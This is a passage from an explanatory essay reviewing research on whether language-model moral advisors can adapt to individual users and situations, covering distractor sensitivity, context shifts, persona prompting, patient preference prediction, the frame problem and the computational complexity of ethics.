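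| Knows what each person would choose | When the person does | Yes | Always |

The second system reproduces the spread of opinion perfectly but agrees with individuals less often than the first (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A system that represents a group more accurately can therefore be worse at predicting its members. Most research on how well language models reflect human morality measures one of the first two kinds of match, but an advisor that adapts to its user needs the third.

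In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 personal dilemmas posted on a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. They compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. For the best single models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. The shares were close when nearly all the commenters agreed, but these models' gap rose to about 34 points when opinion was evenly divided. A model that always gave the same verdict would be 50 points off in an even split, so these models were still heavily one-sided.

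The models' answers also contained a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of all the values in their answers, while people's ten most common made up 35% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the values in the models' answers and less than 6% of those in people's. A user who asked one of these models whether to pay for her brother's studies would probably read a lot about her right to choose, and less about values such as inclusion or her children's welfare.

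To widen the range, Russo and colleagues drew sets of values at random, weighted by how often commenters raised each value on a given topic, and told the model to reason from them. This improved the match with people by 64%. The method helps a system show a user how others might see her problem, but it doesn't identify her own view, and the values it uses could change from one day to the next. The commenters' spread of opinion is also hard to interpret, because it mixes lasting disagreements between people with answers that individuals might have changed a week later.

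Developers and users can try to match a model to an individual through persona prompting, which means telling it to answer as a particular character. In the Reddit study, models given an age and gender to adopt matched the commenters no more closely than the best models without a persona. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured how much personas change a model's moral answers and how consistent those answers are when the questions are repeated. They had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5.

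Changing the character typically moved an answer by about two thirds of a point to one point, depending on the model. Repeating a question to the same character moved it by about 0.3 points in the least consistent models and by less than 0.01 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the researchers had set the models to vary their answers very little. Models can evidently answer from an assigned moral outlook more consistently than people answer from their own. But the characters were descriptions, with no real person's answers to check against, so a model could play Daniel consistently but inaccurately.

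In a more direct test, Dickerson and colleagues took 132 people who had each made 40 kidney decisions, showed a language model 20 of one person's decisions, and asked it to predict the other 20. The eight models got between 51% and 64% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and most did about as well without seeing the 20 decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82%, so the decisions contained information about the person that the language models failed to use.

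It is less clear how much the personal information adds. In a related test on the same 132 people, a model fitted to everyone's pooled decisions, without information about who made each one, was right about 77% of the time. Personal information therefore raised accuracy by perhaps five percentage points, though the two tests used different numbers of decisions. The gain is small because people agree about many of these patients, and an advisor's user would notice it mainly in cases where she disagrees with most people.

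Newer language models may do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest in the test, improved the most from seeing a person's decisions, from 58% to 64%. An advisor could also combine the two methods, using a language model to talk with Ruth and a small statistical model to track her choices. That would be practical only for decisions that someone can describe as a short list of features, such as those about kidney patients in an experiment. Decisions about a dying mother are much harder to describe that way.

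### When nobody can ask the person

In medicine, other people sometimes have to predict a patient's choice. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains the standard of substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, such as a relative, should try to decide as the patient would have.

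Researchers test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in a hypothetical illness and separately asking the surrogates to guess the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In another review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median agreement was 71%, and half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. In one study it covers, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. Some of the remaining error may arise because patients themselves might have answered differently on another day.

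A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that would help surrogates with this task. A basic version would estimate the patient's wishes from those of similar people, while a personalised version would draw on material from the patient's own life, as iSAGE would. A predictor would have to be more than about 71% accurate to outperform the typical surrogate. Keswani and colleagues disclose that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on several of the kidney studies, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., although their finding that many people are hard to predict does not favour the company.

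Better predictions wouldn't satisfy every surrogate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

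## Whether language models pick out and weigh what matters in a situation

If Ruth asks a chatbot whether to fly home, she might write six paragraphs that mention her mother's illness, the emissions, a quarrel with her boss, the ticket price, the weather and an old promise. The kidney patients, by contrast, were described by a short list of features. The chatbot has to identify which of Ruth's details matter before it can weigh them. If it gets that wrong, it will give her poor advice even if it has an accurate description of her priorities.

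### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth to fly out to see her mother. It may be responding to her mother's dying or to signs that Ruth wants to go, or it may give the same advice to anyone who mentions a parent. Ruth can't tell which from one answer, but the difference would affect its advice if the case changed, for instance if her mother had asked for no visitors. An advisor that has to adapt to new situations therefore needs competence, because good answers to familiar cases don't guarantee good answers to unfamiliar ones.

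An article in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, gives an example of the test the team wants. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer if the lie is for a surprise party, but not if it is told on a different day. Haas and colleagues want researchers to include a range of relevant and irrelevant factors in each test question. They also want each question asked in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. May, a philosopher, doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

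In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. A third tested, sometimes only indirectly, whether models could tell which features of a case matter. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. By the survey's count, only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral details in it.

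### New cases with irrelevant detail

In almost all the other papers, the researchers had already picked out some of what matters before the model saw the case. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this pre-highlighting. The writer of a test case leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and ends with a question that makes clear there is a dilemma. Readers also assume that the details in a short story are there for a reason.

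To test how much this helps, the researchers ran two experiments with 12 cases each. They divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. Six language models and a group of lay people did all five. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

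The first experiment used cases from published collections. No model did worse than the lay people on any task, and four did better at finding the relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers took unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and mixed in irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the lay people at finding the relevant features in these stories, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the lay people on both tasks.

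These differences are smaller than they sound. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength based on how often it wins:

chance that judges prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

The researchers set the lay people's strength at 0. Claude's strength at finding relevant features was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so the chance that a judge would prefer its answer to a lay person's fell from about 53% to 41%. The lay people had an advantage because the researchers used only the best of several lay answers to each case. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment and did no better than the lay people, although that may partly reflect what lay judges look for in an answer.

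It is also unclear what caused the models' decline. The second set of cases was new, used plainer language and contained more irrelevant detail, and any of these differences could have made it harder. A model trained on the published cases would lose that advantage on any new case, even one without irrelevant detail. To isolate the effect of irrelevant detail, a study would need to give a model the same case with and without it.

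### The same case with and without noise

Several members of the same research group did this in a 2026 study of moral sensitivity in eight newer models. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases, called MORPH-1K, that cover five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in settings ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or someone else's chat history. These additions don't change what matters in the case, so a morally sensitive model should list much the same features each time.

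The researchers compared the lists with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For two texts with numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, and b₁, b₂ and so on:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here "length" is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The highest possible similarity is 1. Each feature's score is its similarity to the closest match in the other list, and the score for the case is the average of these scores.

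Lists for unrelated cases share some vocabulary, so the researchers also compared the lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases. The average similarity, which they call the floor, was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The models' averages for clean and noisy versions of the same case were 0.80 to 0.86. As a check, the researchers tested a tiny model from 2024. Its scores fell to about the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a gross failure.

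Noise often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but they accept that their similarity measure may be too coarse to detect a subtle but real change. An average can hide one omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of Ruth's case, and noise makes it drop her mother's request for no visitors. To use invented scores, the other seven features match at 0.9, and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.6. The average is (7 × 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 8, or 0.86, which equals the best result in the study even though the model omitted the feature that should reverse its advice.

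Stability doesn't prove sensitivity either. The researchers call it "necessary but not sufficient", because a model could give the same generic list for every case. Their floor partly guards against this, since generic lists would also make unrelated cases look alike, and the models scored well above their floors. But the floor doesn't help detect a mistake that a model makes every time, so a model that overlooked Ruth's promise in both the clean and the noisy version would not be penalized.

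This helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In the 2025 study, judges compared the models' answers with people's, so a model lost marks for missing something a person had noticed. In the 2026 study, the researchers compared each model only with itself. They also favoured cases with the clearest moral vocabulary, whereas the 2025 study had removed such language. The newer models are also more capable, and the researchers had them reason at length. All of these differences favour the newer models, so the models themselves may have improved a lot or only a little.

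Both results could hold for the same model. It might track features described in strong moral words, even in a noisy case, and still miss features described plainly. Ruth would probably describe her mother's request plainly, by saying something like "she said she'd rather we remembered her as she was".

### Verdicts that move when they shouldn't

The emotional stories in MORPH-1K came from an earlier study with a less reassuring result. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short texts and half images. Some were pleasant (such as a picnic), some neutral (a wall) and some unpleasant (a foul smell). The researchers placed each one before a moral question and measured how the model's probability of giving each answer changed.

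In dilemmas with no clear right answer, the texts moved these probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Unpleasant texts raised by 48 points the probability that Gemma 3 4B would call an everyday act wrong. Some effects appeared even where the right answer was obvious, as in a choice between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim. There, unpleasant texts lowered by about 30 points the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action.

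The unpleasantness of the text explains only part of Llama's change. In these cases, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did in any model, so most of Llama's 30-point fall must have come from adding any unrelated text. The unpleasantness clearly did matter for Gemma, because neutral texts did not make it call more everyday acts wrong.

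Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to the distractors. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering also made little difference. In one case, after a story about a messy roommate, its reasoning suggested that the user might be in a bad mood and that this might affect the decision. The model had started predicting what someone in that mood would do instead of deciding what to do, and iSAGE made the same mistake in its advice to Ruth.

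The study's main weakness is that three of its four text models were very small. The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large one, and the researchers say it isn't clear how far the results apply to more powerful models. They also made the models answer almost immediately in most tests, which is not how people use an advisor.

Shaw and colleagues measured verdicts, while MORPH-1K measures lists of features. After reading about a foul smell, a model could list the same features as before but weigh them differently, which would change its advice. Neither study measured both in the same models. For Ruth the verdict matters more, because a chatbot could name all the right considerations and still give her advice that depended on an earlier conversation about drains.

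### Changes that might justify a different answer

A model that gave the same answer in every situation would pass every test of resistance to noise. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) instead studied changes that might justify a different answer. They began with dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". A language model then wrote up to three new versions of each dilemma, which the researchers checked.

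In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The table shows how the researchers changed this dilemma and the average effect of each kind of change across the dilemmas.

| Kind of change | New detail in the hostage case | Shift among people | Average effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent further deaths and crimes | 8.3 points | Largest |
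| Emotion | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 10.5 points | Middle |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 12.2 points | Smallest |

The full set has 302 original dilemmas and 585 altered versions. The researchers put each one to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and calculated:

shift = share of answers that break the rule in the new version − share that break it in the original

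If a model chose to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers (25%) when the hostages were strangers and in 21 of 60 (35%) when they were family, the shift would be 10 percentage points.

Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as models that didn't. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer versions of Llama and DeepSeek, which anyone can download, shifted more. Most models responded most strongly to consequences, but some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion and relationships.

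Whether a shift is an improvement depends on what caused it. The chance to prevent further deaths is a new fact that almost any moral view would give some weight. The screams add little that the model couldn't have guessed, so a model that changes its answer when they are included may be reacting to vivid writing, much as Gemma reacted to unpleasant stories. People disagree about how much it should count that the hostages are family. Someone who thinks every life matters equally would want an advisor whose answer didn't shift at all, while someone who puts family first would want a large shift, so the same average shift can't suit both.

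The shifts went mostly one way, which is some evidence that the models responded to the content, since random instability would push answers in both directions. However, every new detail was meant to favour breaking the rule, so a suggestible model that leaned towards whichever option the extra words supported would produce the same pattern. To rule this out, researchers would need to test irrelevant details that sound like support, such as the gang's leader being rude to waiters, and relevant details that favour keeping the rule. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes.

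### Matching people on the original case and on the change

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas to compare their judgments with the models'. They found that a model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict whether its judgments shifted where people's did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, on only 35%. But OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely when the change involved consequences (a correlation of 0.52, versus 0.40 for GPT-4o mini) or emotion (0.61, versus 0.50).

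These correlations are too imprecise to rank models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers report 18 correlations for the best-matching model from each of six developers, and only three reach that level.

The small sample adds to the problem. Each person saw only one of the four versions of a dilemma, so if the researchers divided people evenly, at most 33 judged any one version. The measured shift in a single dilemma could easily be wrong by 10 points or more, about as much as the shifts themselves. Even the finding that relationships moved people more than consequences did rests on a gap of about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

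The survey suggests that a developer who has checked that a model agrees with people about a fixed set of cases can't assume it will also change its answers where people would. But the survey doesn't show that the two kinds of agreement are unrelated.

The survey also can't show how much any one person shifts, because nobody judged two versions of the same dilemma. An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone became slightly more willing to break the rule for family, or that about one person in eight changed their mind completely and the rest didn't change at all. In the second case, an advisor that shifted by the average amount would suit almost nobody.

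### Adjusting sensitivity inside the model

Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could adjust how strongly a model responds to context, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. They recorded the activations at one layer for an original dilemma and for its altered version, then subtracted the original's activations from the altered version's. This largely cancelled out what the two versions had in common and left the effect of the change. They averaged these differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the model's answer had shifted more. The result is a direction in the model's activations that represents a particular change, such as the involvement of family.

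They then added a multiple of that direction while the model processed new dilemmas:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

They rescaled the result to its original length. The model responded more strongly to the change in context when α was positive and less strongly when it was negative, and at strongly negative values the effect reversed. The adjustment lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points. Telling the model to emphasise or ignore the change was less effective in five of the six comparisons.

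A developer could use this to give Ruth and Daniel different advice without writing a list of weights for either, by strengthening the model's response to family for her and weakening it for him. Sauter and Schirmer similarly suggest that a legal system might need a low sensitivity to context and a personal assistant a higher one. But a fixed value of α would be another static setting. It would make family count for more in Ruth's holiday decision as well as when her mother is dying, so something would still have to recognise which situation she was in. Ruth also couldn't see this setting, whereas she could see the weights in Savulescu and Maslen's design.

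### Weighing considerations against each other

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reason about moral cases, which a shift in their verdicts doesn't reveal. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 cases. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. The researchers then applied the criteria for half of the cases to the reasoning that 14 models produced before giving their answers.

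On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice and 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations. They did worst at explaining how the considerations interact and trade off, meeting 47.9% of those criteria. (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but 47.9% is the average of the figures in its table.) In one case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect the risk that relying on the tutor could weaken students' independent thinking with the effect this could have on their results in coming tournaments.

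An advisor has to trade considerations off when Ruth's priorities conflict, so a score below half matters, but it is less worrying than the same mark on an exam would be. When experts wrote their own high-quality answers to 30 of the cases, in about 500 words each, those answers averaged only 53 to 55 on the benchmark's 100-point scale. A sensible answer rarely makes every point that an expert could list. Some developers also release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so a model could lose marks for considerations that the summary left out.

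Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They had models write the criteria themselves, as the experts had done. In a sample of 100 cases, three leading models' criteria covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' criteria. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, although their ordinary answers to the same cases had scored only 53 to 58. This is good evidence that models can identify far more of the relevant considerations than they include in one answer. The percentages may somewhat overstate the match, because the models' lists also included many points that the experts' didn't, and a longer list has more chances to match.

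Their other result is less convincing. GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the experts' criteria to be too specific, and after it and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them, the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Both models were also among those the researchers scored. Lazar also co-wrote the MORPH-1K study, which warns that using language models to judge each other's moral sensitivity is like having "the students mark each other's homework".

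After the rewriting, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Yet Gemma 3 4B also became 48 points more likely to call everyday acts wrong after reading something unpleasant. So a model can meet nearly all of these criteria and still give verdicts that depend on an irrelevant story, though Gemma might have been steadier if Shaw and colleagues had let it write out an analysis first. Zhu and Lazar themselves accept that a model could do well at writing criteria and still fail in messier situations.

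### From single changes to whole situations

It is hard to combine these results into a verdict on any one model, because the studies tested different abilities in different models.

| Study | Models | Ability tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kilov and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, o1 | Finding and weighting features as well as people do |
| Kilov and colleagues (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Listing the same features despite noise |
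| Shaw and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, plus three small models for images | Keeping the same verdict despite noise |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22 models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek, GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen | Changing the verdict when the context changes |
| Chiu and colleagues | 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 | Covering the points that experts expect |
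| Zhu and Lazar | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and others, some of them very small | Writing the experts' criteria |

The strongest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well at naming considerations, but no study tested whether their verdicts change when relevant details change, or stay the same when only irrelevant details do. The evidence on verdicts comes from older or smaller models, and all of the models studied are less advanced than those in use in late 2026.

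Subject to that caution, the results count against the idea that a language model applies one rigid rule to every case. The models' answers change with the situation, and nobody had to program the relevant circumstances in advance. But the answers may not change for the right reasons or by the right amount. An advisor that adapts to situations must change its answer when Ruth has a reason to fly because her mother is ill, but not when she happens to mention a bad smell. Some of these models gave acceptable answers in standard cases but changed them for no good reason, as Haas and colleagues warn can happen.

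The studies also don't test whether models can handle changes that affect each other, which is harder. Sauter and Schirmer could not test this because they altered one thing at a time. In Ruth's case, a request for no visitors turns her mother's dying from a reason to visit into a reason to stay away. A model that leaned towards visiting whenever Ruth wrote something moving about her mother would pass a test where her mother was dying, but fail if there was also a request for no visitors. COMETH learns from people's judgments of whole scenarios, so it could in principle learn such a pattern, but its predictions were often wrong.

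A good test for an advisor would present the case with neither change, with each change alone, and with both, then repeat all four versions with an added irrelevant paragraph of about the same length and emotional tone. The advice should depend on the combination of illness and request, not on the extra paragraph. Running the test separately for Ruth and Daniel would show whether the advisor also adapts to the person.

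Even an advisor that passed might fail Ruth if she didn't mention the request, because it would have to notice that something was missing and ask about it. This was one of the models' strengths in the 2025 experiments. On the published cases, four of the six models were better than the lay people at identifying further information that would help. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also better at this on the new cases, although it was worse at finding the features already described in them. But the researchers explicitly asked the models what information was missing, and Ruth probably won't, because she wants an answer before the fare goes up.

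## How much general understanding adaptation needs

An advisor needs general knowledge about people to ask Ruth whether her mother wants visitors. It must already know that some dying people don't, which it can't learn from Ruth's weights or the facts she has typed in. Liu and colleagues think an adaptive advisor would need far more than this, because a system that could predict each person's priorities in every situation "may as well be regarded as a form of artificial general intelligence". They don't develop the point because they treat general intelligence as outside the scope of their paper. If they are right, building a fully adaptive advisor would require building a machine that can also do nearly everything else.

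The claim conflates three things: skill at nearly every intellectual task, a broad understanding of human situations, and knowledge of one person. People often have one without the others. Ruth's aunt may have failed every maths exam she sat, but she has nursed three relatives through their last weeks, and her advice about the flight could easily be better than a brilliant engineer's. Ruth's oldest friend may know exactly how Ruth will feel on the plane home but be no help with anyone else's troubles.

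The ability to adapt moral advice isn't completely separate from general understanding, because a moral problem can depend on facts about any subject. Someone who suspects that a colleague has designed an unsafe bridge has to decide whether to report him, and that depends partly on whether the calculations are wrong. An advisor that could check them would be more useful than one that couldn't, but even one that couldn't might suggest having a second engineer look at them before anyone makes an accusation. Most of the time, an advisor needs only to recognise that a technical question matters and know who could answer it.

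### Why no list is long enough

The best argument that adaptation needs general understanding comes from the frame problem in AI, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a problem about logic. A robot that reasons from explicit rules needs rules for what its actions change and what they leave alone, but nobody can write down everything that stays the same when it moves a box.

Philosophers broadened this into a problem about relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant effects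 from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant effects one by one, when the bomb goes off.

Any fact may turn out to matter, and an advisor can't find out which ones do by checking them all. Daniel, for example, plans to say goodbye to his mother by video. If she can no longer hear a voice from a screen, he has a much stronger reason to fly, but nobody listing the moral considerations for air travel would include a parent's hearing. A designer who learned of this case could add hearing to the list, but the list would then miss something else in the next family.

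Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the frame problem to ethics in *What Does the Frame Problem Tell Us about Moral Normativity?* (2009). Cognitive scientists who modelled thinking as the application of explicit rules never found a satisfactory way to pick out what is relevant, though people do this routinely. Horgan and Timmons take this as a sign that human thinking doesn't work by applying such rules. If so, people could master morality without having a complete set of exceptionless principles, and their competence is no evidence that such a set exists.

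This counts heavily against an advisor whose designers fix the list of considerations in advance, but it gives much less support to the claim about general intelligence. People's sense of relevance is patchy. A nurse who sees at once that a patient is frightened may miss the one clause that matters in a rental contract. Her skill seems to come from long experience of a kind of situation rather than from general ability. This weakens the argument that the ability to judge relevance and general intelligence probably go together because the only creatures known to solve the relevance problem are generally intelligent.

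The problem also arose for machines that work from explicit rules, but a language model doesn't rely on a finite list of relevant facts. Experiments can test whether it notices the relevant ones. In experiments on moral sensitivity, recent models identified most of what mattered, while some older models changed their verdicts in response to the mention of a foul smell.

### The cost of considering every combination

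Even an advisor with a complete list would have to work out what the considerations amount to together. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains the difficulty with a salad bar. A diner can make a decent salad quickly by rating each ingredient from −10 to +10 and taking everything that scores above zero. With 1,000 ingredients, that takes 1,000 ratings. But this method puts sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, which the diner finds disgusting despite loving both. If the taste of a mixture can't be worked out from its parts, the only way to be sure of the best salad is to rate every possible mixture:

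number of possible salads = 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of ingredients

Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, and at one rating per second the diner would need 34 years. At a billion ratings per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (The paper gives 37 billion years, which looks like a slip.)

The quick method is a weighted sum, which can fail when moral considerations interact, as it does with the tomatoes. Her mother's illness is a reason for Ruth to visit, but not when combined with a request for no visitors. Handling such combinations takes very little computation for a short list, since Savulescu and Maslen's nine values make only 511. However, each item a designer adds to avoid missing something roughly doubles that number, so a longer list eases the frame problem but makes the combinations harder to handle.

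Stenseke finds similar difficulties in all three of the main families of ethical theory, whether a machine has to predict consequences, reason from rules or learn virtue from experience, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Many results of this kind depend on P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproved conjecture which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. They also concern finding the best possible answer in the worst case, so they do not rule out finding a good enough answer quickly.

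None of this supports Liu and colleagues, because a generally intelligent machine would face just as many combinations, and so would a person. Stenseke suggests that the same limits may apply to human minds, in which case a moral theory can't reasonably require people to solve problems beyond those limits. Ruth's aunt gives good advice without considering a billion combinations, and an AI advisor could do the same if it could identify which ones to ignore.

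According to Liu and colleagues, people use selective attention to view a decision through a single lens. They say a general advisor isn't supposed to do this, but it is hard to see how any advisor could avoid it. Selective attention can go wrong, as when people overlook the intentions of someone outside their own group. Without it, though, an advisor could keep deliberating until it was too late to act, like the robot that sits outside the room until the bomb explodes.

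### Advisors for a single kind of decision

The easiest way to avoid both problems is to limit the advisor to one kind of decision. Such an advisor can work with little intelligence. In the kidney studies, a small neural network predicted most of a person's decisions from 20 of their other decisions. If patients differ in eight features and every pair of features can interact, a model would need 8 weights for the features and 28 for the pairs, which an ordinary laptop could estimate in seconds.

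Such a model is not generally intelligent, but it adapts to the person, and to the situation as far as the eight features describe it. It can do this because the researchers had already used their own understanding of human situations to decide which facts about a patient could matter, so the model only had to learn about one person.

Liu and colleagues propose a similarly limited advisor for doctors, built on the four principles of clinical ethics. They expect it to be most useful to doctors who lack information or have to act in an emergency, and to hospitals with few ethicists. In one of their examples, a patient who may not be fully capable of deciding refuses an obviously beneficial treatment. The advisor would help the doctor work out what each principle requires in this case and weigh them.

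Lukas Meier and colleagues built a simple advisor of this kind in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). The advisor covers three of the four principles, which are doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Its algorithm represents a case as a network of factors with weighted links, and the team adjusted it using machine learning on a set of clinical cases. They called the first results promising but warned of weaknesses and left open whether hospitals should trust a machine with such decisions.

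Suppose Mrs Hale, who is 81 and slightly confused, refuses an operation on her infected leg. Respect for autonomy favours accepting her refusal, and the duty to do good favours trying to persuade her. She is refusing because her husband has dementia and she is afraid to leave him alone, which can't be inferred from either principle. If the hospital found someone to stay with him for a week, she would probably agree to the operation, and the two principles would no longer conflict.

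The two advisors would fall short here in different ways. The four principles are so broad that almost any consideration fits under one of them, so Liu and colleagues' advisor could account for the husband, but only if someone recognized that he was relevant. In Meier and colleagues' algorithm, a fact can affect the result only if it bears on one of the inputs they chose, so a husband at home may make no difference. Because they left out justice, their algorithm also couldn't help decide which of two patients should get a hospital's only bed.

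How much this matters depends on the doctor. One who has sat with Mrs Hale for ten minutes will know about the husband, and so can supply the broad understanding that the algorithm lacks. A doctor in a hurry, the kind Liu and colleagues most want to help, may never have asked. The algorithm will still give that doctor a recommendation, with no sign that anything is missing, because it can't recognise a gap in its list without knowing about things that aren't on it. The software could partly remedy this in a simple way by always prompting the doctor to record why the patient refused and who else the decision affects.

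A limited advisor can also learn the wrong priorities. Liu and colleagues ask whether it would learn from experts' verdicts on particular cases or from records of past decisions, and point out that the records are only as good as the decisions. They note that an advisor for police officers that learned from past policing would be unlikely to give ethical advice about encounters with Black citizens. In a hospital, an advisor trained on past consultations would pick up the priorities of the doctors and ethicists who took part. It could adapt very well from case to case and still treat every patient who refuses an operation as a typical one.

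Even so, a limited system is easier to test. Richter observes that developers can test a system with one purpose, such as detecting cancer, for safety, but a chatbot may act as a partner, therapist or advisor, and it isn't clear how to test it in all those roles. The hospital algorithm may overlook Mrs Hale's husband, but its developers can find out how often it makes such mistakes.

### Whether larger models come closer to people

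If adaptation needed general ability, one might expect moral judgment to improve as models become more capable overall. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this with dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The study covered 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the characters' ages, their number, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

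For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the chance that a model would save someone, and compared that with the same figure for people:

distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m₁ is the first factor's effect on the model's choices, and h₁ is its average effect on people's choices. A model that weighed all nine factors exactly as the average person does would have a distance of zero.

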